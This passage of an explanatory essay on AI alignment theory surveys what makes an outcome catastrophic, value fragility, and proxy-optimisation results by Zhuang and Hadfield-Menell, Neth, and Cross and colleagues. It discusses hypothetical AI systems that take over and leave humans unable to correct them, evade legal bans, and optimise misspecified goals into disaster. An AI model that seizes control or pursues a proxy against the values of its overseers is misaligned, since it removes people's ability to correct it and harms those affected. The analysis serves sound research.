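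But they would have lost any means of correcting the AI, so their good lives would last only as long as it kept its current aims. A floor on expected value accounts for that danger, but a measure of current wellbeing does not. The takeover might not exceed limits on deaths and damage. California's law covers a model that evades its developer's control, but only if the event threatens casualties or damage above the law's limits.

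### Humans replaced by AIs whose lives go well

Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as the human population falling to zero without a morally valuable successor. If AIs with lives worth living replaced humans, that wouldn't be extinction under this definition, and the future could still realise most of its potential value. Thorstad mentions this possibility as one way to deny that human disempowerment must be a catastrophe, since our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

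Many people care how the replacement happens. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describes a "loss of control" as a scenario in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up "sidelined, or dead". He excludes voluntary transfers of power. For him, the important contrast is between rogue AIs and everyone else, including AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control. The same final population of thriving AIs could therefore result from a loss of control or from a free decision, and a floor based only on the final state would not distinguish between them.

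The floor on deaths distinguishes between some extinction outcomes. If the AIs killed eight billion people, they would plainly cross it, but if people chose to have fewer children and died of old age, it might never apply. Whether extinction crosses the present-world floor depends on whether that floor protects the people alive now or requires only that whoever exists later live at least as well.

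The case also assumes that AIs can have good lives. If they have no experiences, a future full of them might be worth no more than the paperclips, at least to people who think experience is what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future societies might treat digital beings as property and make their lives much worse than they could be, or might give them full voting rights, after which a fast-growing digital population could outvote humans on everything. On views that prize distinctively human values, being outvoted could mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

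In the table, the share floor is half the value of the best achievable future, which is Moorhouse and MacAskill's threshold for a "mostly-great" future. The harm floor is set at California's limits.

| Outcome | Half of the best achievable future | As good as the present world | California's limits on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional world war, then full recovery | Can pass | Fails during the war, can pass afterwards | Fails |
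| Universe of money or paperclips | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sudden human extinction, no successor | Fails | Fails, unless the present is bad on balance | Fails |
| Humans comfortable but permanently powerless | Fails if the rest of the future is worthless | Can pass | Passes if the takeover does little damage |
| Humans replaced by thriving AIs | Can pass if AI lives count | Depends on whose lives count | Depends on how the humans disappear |
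| Safe future with a small share of its potential | Fails | Can pass | Can pass |

### Safe futures that achieve little

The safe but modest future in the last row may be the most likely of these outcomes if MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) is right. The series, which includes *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that humanity could avoid every near-term catastrophe and still miss most of the value it could have achieved.

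MacAskill distinguishes *Surviving*, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from *Flourishing*, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. To illustrate, he sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

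With S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the ratio of the second gain to the first is

S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F

With MacAskill's numbers, this ratio is 4 × 9 = 36. If Surviving is 95% and Flourishing is 5%, it is 361. But if Surviving is 50% and Flourishing is 90%, it is about 0.11, so removing the risks to survival would gain nine times as much. The argument depends heavily on both estimates, and people who expect a misaligned AI to take over will start with a very different estimate of Surviving.

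MacAskill's low estimate of Flourishing comes from the many ways a pleasant future could go wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a *common-sense utopia* of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, with no war, a restored natural world and little animal suffering. That future could still be tiny compared with what was possible, or forbid the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural. Even a much larger civilisation could go wrong by consisting of nearly identical lives, if diversity matters, or by letting whoever arrived first claim the resources of space. Its inhabitants might be content and never notice the flaw.

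They suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, so that one very low factor makes the total value low. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. In a simple version of the model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that higher score.

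This result depends heavily on treating the five factors as independent. If one underlying quality, such as how wisely a society makes decisions, gave all five the same score, about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the 99.9th-percentile future. The true share may lie between this figure and the one for independent factors, since a society that handles one moral question well is probably more likely to handle others well. The model also starts every factor at zero, so it leaves out futures worse than extinction.

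If safe futures do vary this much, maximising the chance of an OK outcome can be a mistake. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If the undamaged future is worth 1 and there are no other risks, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and forming it has an expected value of 0.95. Maxipok still favours forming it, because that maximises the chance of an OK outcome.

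Bostrom's rule works better if futures are either very good or nearly worthless, and he has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful in that case. One reason to expect this split is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was nearly as good as possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to change. The paper adds that even if very rich people spend most of their wealth on moral goals once they have everything they want for themselves, those goals could be mistaken. They might, for example, fill the cosmos with temples to a favourite god.

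One commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that the rule may be a valuable heuristic even if its strong form is false. That seems fair when a choice affects only the risk of catastrophe, as is often the case in work on dangerous AI. The heuristic is less helpful in cases like the world government, which would improve safety but make the future worse in other lasting ways.

Another reply is that, with AI, survival and flourishing both depend on solving alignment. The commenter who warned about the paperclip maker thinks that solving it would probably bring a nearly optimal future and that failing would kill everyone. If so, the chance of survival matters far more than the differences between futures in which people survive. But this assumes that whoever directs a superintelligent system would direct it well. Carlsmith's definition of success requires only that some humans have safe access to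 the main benefits of such a system, and he explicitly allows for a totalitarian regime that has this access and uses it badly.

MacAskill's standard also conflicts with common sense. *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that, intuitively, nothing would justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. But in terms of expected value, refusing that gamble shows only that the utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the better future. To show that it is worth at least half, people would have to refuse a coin toss between extinction and the best feasible future. Most people probably would refuse, but Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between thinking a gamble has the better prospects and thinking it right to take. People may reject the coin toss because they have no right to risk everyone's lives, in which case their refusal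 is little evidence of how good the utopia is.

Carlsmith would accept a safe future without the main benefits of superintelligence if necessary, and calls this outcome a "costly non-failure". How much would be lost depends partly on whether people could still obtain those benefits later. They might lose very little from a fifty-year pause, but a permanent ban could deprive them of most of what was possible.

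MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that it is unclear how much we can achieve by working on Flourishing. He lists some promising areas, such as reducing the risk that a few people gain too much power, but claims only that this work is of roughly similar priority to preventing catastrophe. He thinks we have almost no idea what an ideal future would look like, so he suggests aiming for *viatopia*, a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. It would probably have very low existential risk, many moral views, thoughtful ways of making major decisions and many futures still open. A society could be poor and quarrelsome and still meet that standard, but probably not if it had a permanent ruler, even if it were rich and contented.

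## Goals that leave something out

The system that maximised its account balance had almost nothing in its goal. A careful developer would include far more, such as health, friendship, freedom and knowledge, but might still forget something. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single value could make the whole future worthless.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. An AI system with nearly every human value except this one might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another system might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might value everything except conscious experience, and make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admitted that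 he wasn't sure this last case was possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that some omissions from an AI's goals would be fatal, though not all. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities so important that losing any one of them would cost most of the future's expected value. Adding "avoid repetition" to the goal might not be enough to capture boredom, since, as he pointed out, nobody would want to get bored with breathing.

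### The argument as premises

The essay is short, and Yudkowsky wrote that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. A future that lacks certain features, such as variety or consciousness, is almost worthless however good it is in other respects.
2. A system whose goal leaves out a feature won't produce it for its own sake.
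3. The system won't produce much of the feature as a means to something else either, because its resources do more for its goal elsewhere.
4. The system is powerful enough to shape the whole future, and nobody is left who can restore what is missing.

If all four are true, the system produces a future with almost no value.

Some people dispute the second premise because they expect a superintelligent mind to notice that its goal is mistaken and correct it. Yudkowsky replied that changing a goal for the better requires a standard of what is better, and the relevant standard exists only in human brains. A paperclip maximiser would judge any change to its goal by how many paperclips it would produce.

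One objection to the third premise is that boredom evolved because it was useful, so any successful mind should have it. Yudkowsky answered that a mind needs to explore only until it finds a good enough option, which it can then repeat indefinitely. To estimate how little variety this requires, suppose a system will have a million experiences, can repeat any it has already had, and gets a random score between 0 and 1 from each new one. Once its best experience scores 0.999, trying something new scores about half a point less on average than repeating the best. A new experience beats the best only once in a thousand tries, and then by 0.0005 on average, so the expected gain over a million repeats is also about half a point. The system should therefore stop searching at about this stage, which takes roughly a thousand tries to reach, and about 99.9% of its experiences would be repeats.

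The first premise depends on how the features of a good future combine. It fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, in which value is a product of factors, but if value is a sum, losing one feature removes only what that feature contributed. As an analogy for the product model, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. They think this person's wellbeing might be much closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. That is a big loss, but most people would still call such a life worth living, so the analogy supports a weaker premise than Yudkowsky's.

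The fourth premise is about the world rather than value. If people can still change the system's goal, an omission is a mistake they can fix when they notice it. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the system has already removed everyone who would want to fix the omission.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar argument in a later book. They wrote that a machine could feel joy if people carefully built it to, but that filling the future with flourishing people isn't the most efficient way to satisfy alien preferences. The economist Robin Hanson quotes and replies to them in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. He suspects that they see changes in the values of humanity's other descendants as minor or unimportant. This is a fair challenge, because human values also change over the centuries, and a strict version of fragility would imply that those changes are bad too. The 2009 essay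 partly answers it by requiring the future to inherit people's "metamorals" as well as their morals, which would include the standards people use to judge whether a change in values is an improvement. A future very unlike the present could still meet those standards, but the answer doesn't cover changes that happen without anyone judging them.

### Why the missing features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical model in which something like the second and third premises leads to a theorem. It has four parts:

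1. A list of numbers describes the state of the world, one for each feature people care about. More of any feature is better, and each feature has a minimum, the lowest value it can take.
2. All the features share a cost limit. Raising any of them adds to the cost, so once the world is at the limit, people can have more of one thing only by accepting less of another.
3. The system's proxy rises with some of the features and ignores the rest, which are called unmentioned features. (The next section deals with proxies that include every feature.)
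4. The system keeps changing the world, within the cost limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. At first the service ranks posts at random or by date, which leaves diversity and wellbeing high. Revenue is easy to measure but wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers give the system a proxy based only on revenue and engagement quality. True value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of the four the proxy included.

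If no feature can go below zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, those two features each end at about 7.1, while diversity and wellbeing end at 0, for a total of about 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with each feature at 5.

According to the theorem, if the process settles in a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose that the system has finished and one omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, and the system could use those resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the system can't have finished.

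The proof holds however much people care about the unmentioned feature and however little the proxy gains from the exchange. A perfect optimiser would give up all remaining community wellbeing if the last tiny increase in revenue required it.

### When the loss has no limit

A feature at its minimum isn't always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not even be worse than the alternatives. They therefore add a condition, *compactness*, under which they can guarantee a loss.

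For any level of true value, compactness requires the set of states that reach it within the cost limit to be closed and bounded. This set ignores the features' minimums for now. Moving indefinitely in one direction will therefore eventually break the cost limit or push true value below that level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under this condition, true value can end below any chosen level if an unmentioned feature has a low enough minimum. Among the states that reach that level, one has the highest proxy score. If the unmentioned feature can fall further from there, the system can lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score above that of every state that reaches the level. The new state's true value must therefore be below the level. The system ends with a proxy score at least this high, so its final state must also fall below the level. The paper also proves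 the converse, that this can be guaranteed for every such proxy and every level only if compactness holds.

Compactness holds, for example, if value and cost are both sums over the features, the value gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as a feature grows, and the cost of raising a feature by one unit never falls below some fixed amount. Diminishing returns widened the tolerable range in Armstrong's example, where the AI's goal included both goods. When the proxy ignores one of the goods, diminishing returns only make each further increase in the other worth less to people, and the system still pursues those increases.

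The recommendation service can't illustrate an unlimited loss, because a large negative number has a large square and would exceed the service's cost limit. An example with two features works better.

### Happiness without beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth examines the model in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). In his main example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true value is x + y. Neither feature can go below zero, and the cost limit is

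2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature requires, so an even split is best. Happiness and beauty are then each about 3.32, and true value is about 6.64.

Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The system raises happiness as far as it can by reducing beauty to 0. That leaves 2^x = 19, so happiness and true value both end at about 4.25.

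Whether this is a loss depends on the starting state, whose true value is this section's floor for a tolerable outcome. The table also gives the highest value reached along the way, assuming the system doesn't reduce beauty until the cost limit forces it to.

| Starting happiness and beauty | True value at the start | Highest true value on the way | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
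| 2 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

From the first starting point, true value falls back to 6 when happiness reaches 4 and beauty has dropped to 2. At that point, another small increase in happiness lowers beauty by about four times as much, and at the end by 19 times as much. From the second starting point, people end up slightly better off than they began, but they lose most of the gains they had made when happiness was at 4. Anyone who compared only the start with the end would conclude that the proxy had worked.

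Neth's first criticism of the compactness theorem uses the second starting point. The example satisfies compactness, yet optimising the proxy leaves people better off than before, because beauty can't fall below 0. The theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum is low enough, and in practice it may not be. The next table changes only the minimum for beauty in Neth's example.

| Minimum for beauty | Happiness at the end | True value at the end |
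|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, however ugly the world becomes. Lowering the minimum from −5 to −10 raises happiness by only about 0.002. Once the minimum is well below zero, each further unit of lost beauty therefore lowers true value by almost exactly one unit.

The other criticism is that compactness excludes any scale of value with a lowest level. If no state can be worse than some fixed level, then every state reaches that level, including states in which beauty is minus a billion. The set of states that reach it has no boundary in that direction, so compactness fails. Neth finds this requirement implausible, since a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He adds that scales without limits cause problems for decisions under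 uncertainty.

To show that failure doesn't require compactness, he replaces x + y with an S-shaped curve:

true value = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x + y))

The new scale runs from 0 to 1 and ranks every state in the same order as before, so the proxy still leads away from the best state, but the loss is much smaller. From a start with 3 units of each feature, true value falls from about 0.998 to 0.986. Someone maximising expected utility on this scale would accept no more than about a 1.2% risk of the worst possible outcome to avoid that fall. Neth is right that true value still falls, but whether people could live with the result also depends on how far it falls.

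### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. The weaker one, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every state with the highest achievable true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy drives all the unmentioned features to their minimums, so under this condition the result can't be one of those states.

He defends the condition by imagining the features as parties bargaining over fixed resources. The proxy represents only some of the parties, but the best settlement for all of them would probably give something to at least one of the unrepresented parties.

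Minimal Balance can fail, as in a case Neth gives where the cost limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Moving a unit from x to y always raises true value by one. If neither feature can go below zero, the system ends with x at 0 and y at 5. True value is then 10, the highest achievable, so leaving x out of the proxy does no harm. If the proxy were x instead, true value would end at 5.

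When Minimal Balance holds, it shows only that people could have done better, which is a weak reason to fear a system because most tolerable futures fall short of the best. If people start with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, for example, the condition holds and they still gain.

*Actual Balance*, the stronger condition, requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Together with the theorem about unmentioned features, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. In the happiness and beauty example, no achievable state without beauty is worth more than about 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, with a value of 6, but fails if both start at 2, with a value of 4.

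Neth's everyday example is a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. Staff might do better overall by publishing many more papers that are each a little less significant. But maximising the count will eventually do harm if papers with no significance, however many, would leave the department worse off than it is today.

Assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion. If the system is certain to minimise the feature, saying that every state with the feature minimised is worse than the present is almost the same as predicting harm. The condition is still useful because it shows what people would have to disagree about. Most would probably accept it for consciousness. Fewer would accept it for beauty if losing beauty came with a huge increase in happiness, and people who think the present world is bad on balance may reject it for many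 features.

Both conditions allow scales of value with a lowest level. Actual Balance depends only on how people rank states, not on numerical values, which Neth counts in its favour because it assumes less about value. But a ranking alone doesn't distinguish a slight decline from a catastrophe. To do that, Neth uses numerical values and defines *actual proxy loss* as the value of the starting state minus the value of the final one. In his example, the loss is about 1.75 from the first starting state and −0.25 from the second.

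Actual Balance is also weaker than what Yudkowsky's first premise requires. We can represent that premise in Neth's example by making true value the product of happiness and beauty instead of their sum. True value then starts at 9 or 4 and ends at 0 either way, because no amount of happiness makes up for having no beauty. With this change, Actual Balance holds from any starting point that has some happiness and some beauty.

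All these results concern the state the system eventually reaches and don't cover how long it takes to get there. People might stop the system before then, which is part of Neth's advice on avoiding the failure (see "Systems that aim for a range instead of a maximum"). Other forces in the world might also keep it from ever minimising the unmentioned features.

### When an omission is tolerable

Leaving a feature out does little harm if its minimum is high. In the second table, a minimum of 2 for beauty gives a final value of 6, which is no worse than starting with 3 units of each feature. People can create such minimums, for example by banning factories from dumping waste in a river. However, a powerful enough AI system might evade the ban.

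Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the strictest version of this protection, in which the system keeps every unmentioned feature at its starting value. If the proxy weights the remaining features correctly, every increase in the proxy raises true value by the same amount. In Neth's example, a system that kept beauty at 3 would reach a true value of 6.58, nearly the best possible. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the system must leave unchanged a large set of features that people may not be able to list.

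Omitting a feature can also be harmless if that feature rises with the proxy. This cannot happen in the model, where lowering an unmentioned feature always makes room for something else. Suppose instead that people need beautiful surroundings to be happy, so that happiness can never exceed beauty by more than 1. A system that maximises happiness under Neth's cost limit then has to keep beauty at about 2.74, with happiness at about 3.74. True value is 6.47, close to the best possible, even though beauty is not part of the proxy.

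Neth notes that the theorem applies even when people care about only one feature and use another as a proxy because the two have usually risen together. If both draw on the same resources, strong optimisation of the proxy drives the feature people care about to its minimum. Preventing this requires a link between the two that the system can't get around, which becomes harder to guarantee as the system grows more capable. For example, people who want to feel that they have helped a friend usually have to help one today, but Yudkowsky's second example describes a mind that can produce the feeling directly.

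Finally, a feature may not compete for resources at all. A chess program on a laptop has a goal that leaves out nearly everything people value, but ruining friendships or polluting rivers would hardly help it win. A more powerful system with the same goal might win more games by acquiring extra computers, which need land, electricity and cooling water. The goal would leave out the same things, but more of them would now compete with it for resources.

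## Goals that include everything but get it slightly wrong

A developer who included everything of value in an AI's goal could still misjudge how good one outcome is, or how much beauty people would give up for a little more happiness. Cross and colleagues study whether errors like these are enough to cause disaster. In their model, researchers train a system, check that its goal closely resembles true value, and release it to optimise the world with ever more power. Cross and colleagues try three versions of the check and ask whether a disastrous goal could pass each one.

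### What makes a goal catastrophic

Their optimiser is the broad one from the opening section, with the added requirement that probability must concentrate on the top-scoring states as power grows. Otherwise, a rule could keep raising the expected score by gambling. At power n, for example, it might give a probability of 1/n to a state that scores n² and the rest to states that score zero. The expected score would be n, which grows without limit, even as a score of zero became more and more likely. When scores are bounded above and below, as in all the theorems below, any rule that drives the expected score to its maximum already meets this requirement.

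The floor in this section is a number, η (eta). A goal is *η-catastrophic* if optimising it pushes expected true value to η or below in the limit, for any starting probabilities and any optimiser. If η is the lowest true value in the model, the goal is fully catastrophic.

When the number of states is finite, this means that a goal is η-catastrophic if every state it ranks first, including ties, has a true value of η or less. If even one of the tied states has a true value above η, the goal is not η-catastrophic, because some optimiser would choose that state. Such a goal can still lead to disaster if the optimiser chooses a bad state from the tie.

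What counts as "catastrophic" also depends on which states the model includes. Gans's proxy for chatbot answers counts as fully catastrophic because it ranks the worst of the three answers first, even though that answer has a 40% chance of being good enough to show a user.

### One wrong state

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, each with a true value between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (the best). The researchers let the proxy give the wrong value to no more than a fixed share of the states.

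Cross and colleagues use the example of a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. If only one train turns, there is a delay, and if both turn, they crash.

| Result | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
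| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, but a powerful system that pursues it will crash the trains. A check that allows a 25% error rate accepts this proxy. Any stricter check allows no errors, because the smallest possible error is one state in four.

The same construction works in any finite world where no state is perfect and some states are better than others. The goal copies the true value of every state except the worst, which it gives a score of 1. This goal has only one error but is fully catastrophic, so only a check that demands an exact copy can exclude it. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, and the check would have to rule out an error rate of 0.1%. With thirty switches, it would have to rule out one error in about a billion.

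One mistake is no longer enough if people consider some states perfect. The proxy can't score anything above 1, so a crash with a score of 1 only ties with the perfect states, and some optimiser would choose one of those instead. To be fully catastrophic, the proxy has to underrate every perfect state and also overrate a terrible one. As long as people assign at least three different values across the states, a fully catastrophic proxy exists only if the check allows an error rate of at least

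(number of perfect states + 1) ÷ (number of all states)

For a world of 1,000 states, this gives the following thresholds.

| Perfect states | Error rate at which a fully catastrophic proxy can pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 10.1% |
| 500 | 50.1% |

People who would be fully satisfied with a tenth of all states can therefore tolerate far more error than people who would be fully satisfied with none. This is encouraging for anyone who, like Armstrong, thinks many futures would be acceptable.

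But "perfect" has to mean exactly 1. If the hundred best states are worth 0.999 instead, the threshold drops back to 0.1%, because one bad state with a score of 1 outranks them all. The protection comes from a ceiling that people's values and the proxy share, so it requires values that saturate completely instead of always leaving room for a little more.

Staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee a good result either. Suppose there are 100 perfect states, and the proxy's only error is ranking the worst state equal to them. A system that follows the Boltzmann rule from equal starting probabilities ends up equally likely to choose any of the 101. Its expected true value is about 0.99, with about a 1% chance of the worst state. If the worst state is human extinction, few people would call that tolerable. A system that jumps straight to one of the top-ranked states might choose the worst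 state every time.

### Spikes between the samples

Most of the world doesn't come as a list of states, so in their second version Cross and colleagues describe a state by several numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. True value and the proxy both vary continuously, and both reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The check is also less strict. It draws states at random, counts an error only when the proxy misses by more than some tolerance, and requires the error rate to stay below a chosen limit.

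Some fully catastrophic proxy passes, however small the tolerance and the limit. One such proxy is a copy of true value with its highest and lowest values trimmed by less than the tolerance, plus a spike and a dip. The spike rises to 1 at the worst state, and the dip falls to 0 somewhere else so that the proxy still uses the whole scale. The proxy reaches 1 only at the tip of the spike, so a strong enough optimiser ends up there. Making the spike and the dip thinner lowers the chance that a random sample lands on either, without changing the spike's height.

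Ten thousand random samples have about a 99% chance of missing a spike that covers a millionth of the world. A spike can be tiny without being very narrow in any one direction. Ten atoms have thirty coordinates in total, so a region that spans a tenth of the range of each coordinate fills only one part in 10^30 of the space.

If the researchers know the worst state and test exactly that one, no proxy that passes can peak there. But a passing proxy can peak right beside it, where true value is almost as low. Cross and colleagues note that an η-catastrophic proxy still exists for every η above zero.

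Cross and colleagues claim only that such proxies exist. They call the spiked proxy unnatural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Working out how likely a catastrophic proxy is would require a probability for each goal that training might produce. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, so one could assume that goals with shorter computer programs are more likely. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and they point out that the choice of language can make any given function as likely or as unlikely as one wants. Their theorem does show that passing the test doesn't prove a proxy is safe.

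### The right features with the wrong weights

Their third version is closer to the models in the previous section. The system's proxy includes every feature that people care about, and more of any feature always raises the proxy score. The proxy can be wrong only about how much of one feature is worth giving up for another. Neth had suggested studying proxies of this kind, because a goal can include everything and still be simpler than what people want.

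A system with such a goal ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the boundary from Armstrong's argument where more of one feature always means less of another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the achievable amount of each feature is limited, every point on the frontier is optimal for some proxy that gives value to every feature. An η-catastrophic proxy of this kind therefore exists exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

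In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and aims to serve many meals and satisfy its customers. Its ingredient budget is fixed, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. The frontier runs from a few excellent meals to a huge number of meals that nobody enjoys. That second extreme is as much on the frontier as the middle is, because no other plan serves as many people. A goal that gave a full point for each meal and a tiny fraction of a point for satisfaction could lead the system there, even though its designers had included both in its goal.

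Neth's example gives a rough idea of how wrong the weights have to be to matter. In it, people value happiness and beauty equally, under the constraint 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. Suppose the proxy includes both but gives happiness a weight of w and beauty a weight of 1 − w. The system stops where 2^happiness = 20w and 2^beauty = 20(1 − w), unless beauty reaches its minimum of zero first.

| Weight on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
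|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 60% | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 90% | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 95% or more | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

An error of ten percentage points in the weights reduces true value by less than 1%. At 95%, the result is the same as if the proxy had left beauty out. So, as the theorem shows, including a feature in the proxy guarantees very little, but in this example the weights have to be badly wrong before people lose much.

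Giving a feature even a small weight in the proxy can prevent a large loss when that feature could otherwise fall very low. If beauty could drop to −10, optimising a proxy that ignored it would produce a true value of −5.68, as the previous section showed. Giving beauty a weight of 5% would raise the true value to 4.25, because lowering beauty below zero frees so few resources that it would not raise the proxy's score. Beauty would fall to −5 only if its weight were as low as about 0.16%. This result depends on the steeply rising costs in Neth's example. With linear costs and values, small errors in the weights can matter far more, as they did for Armstrong's q.

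The shape of the frontier matters as much as the weights. If people can have the most happiness and the most beauty at the same time, the frontier is a single point, and every proxy that values both leads there. At the other extreme, a proxy that values every feature can be fully catastrophic for some people only if the world contains a state that can't be compared with any other, because every alternative has more of one feature and less of another. Cross and colleagues consider both shapes unnatural. In most realistic cases, then, a proxy with the right features and the wrong weights would leave people somewhere between the best achievable state and the worst. How far down depends on how bad the worst part of the frontier is.

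### A limit on the largest error

The spiked proxy passes its test because the test limits how often the proxy is badly wrong, and not how wrong it can be. Suppose instead that the proxy and true value never differ by more than δ (delta) in any state at all. Let *best* be the state with the highest true value and *chosen* the one that the proxy ranks first. Then

true value of chosen ≥ proxy score of chosen − δ ≥ proxy score of best − δ

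proxy score of best − δ ≥ true value of best − 2δ

The middle step on the first line holds because *chosen* scores at least as high as *best* on the proxy, and the other steps use the limit on the error. The chosen outcome is therefore at most 2δ worse than the best possible one, however powerful the system is.

At the railway junction, any δ below 0.1 keeps the loss below 0.2. The second-best state is 0.2 worse than the best, so the system has to send both trains straight on. In general, if people want the outcome to be worth at least η, a δ of at most half the gap between η and the best achievable value is enough.

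A similar argument covers systems that are only partly optimised. Their expected proxy score never falls as their power grows, so their expected true value never drops more than 2δ below where it started. A goal that is slightly wrong in this sense can do only slight harm, which is the opposite of what people usually mean when they call value fragile.

The proof also assumes more than it needs. It only requires that the proxy not overrate any state by more than δ, and not underrate the best state by more than δ. Underrating bad or mediocre states does no harm, however many there are. Designers should worry about errors where the proxy greatly overrates a state, and would do well to make it underrate anything unfamiliar.

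Winter Cross, who proved the main theorems, accepts that this check would keep out the worst goals as δ shrinks, but doubts that researchers could enforce it. The largest error can jump when either true value or the proxy changes in one tiny region, so researchers would have to check the error in every state the system could bring about. If they knew that the error changes only slowly from one state to the next, they could test a grid of states and estimate the error between them. But even for ten atoms, a grid with ten points for each coordinate has 10^30 points. Researchers would also need to put true value and the proxy on a common scale, the problem Wentworth raised about adding utilities.

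Developers can describe a condition that would rule out disaster, but they can't check whether a system meets it. The tests they can run only sample the system's judgements, so passing them doesn't rule out disaster.

### Are other people near misses too?

All three versions treat true value as a single function, but Katja Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people's values differ, so the values we would accept form a region rather than a single point. An AI system's goal inside that region would be no further from your values than other people's values already are, and most of us don't think the future is worthless unless we personally get to decide it.

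Joe Carlsmith turns this observation around in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. As he reconstructs the case for fragility, a slightly wrong goal and the right one agree over the limited range of situations that anyone has examined, but may stop agreeing over the far larger range that extreme optimisation searches. The state that scores highest on the wrong goal may then be no better by the right one than a state picked at random. The argument sets no minimum size for the difference between the goals, so Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't also apply to two humans.

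Carlsmith gives examples in which small differences between people seem to lead them to want very different futures. He has friends who would be happy with two of the futures that Yudkowsky considered worthless, one in which a single experience repeats endlessly and one of pleasant illusions. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, often read the same blogs as negative utilitarians and think in similar ways, yet with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Two classical utilitarians could also disagree about exactly which kind of pleasure is best. Many people mainly want good things for themselves and their families, so even two people with identical tastes may want very different futures.

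The same reasoning would apply to a single person over time. Reading a book or falling in love slightly changes a person's values, and on the strictest view of the fragility of value, their earlier self should regard their later self as no better than a paperclip maximiser.

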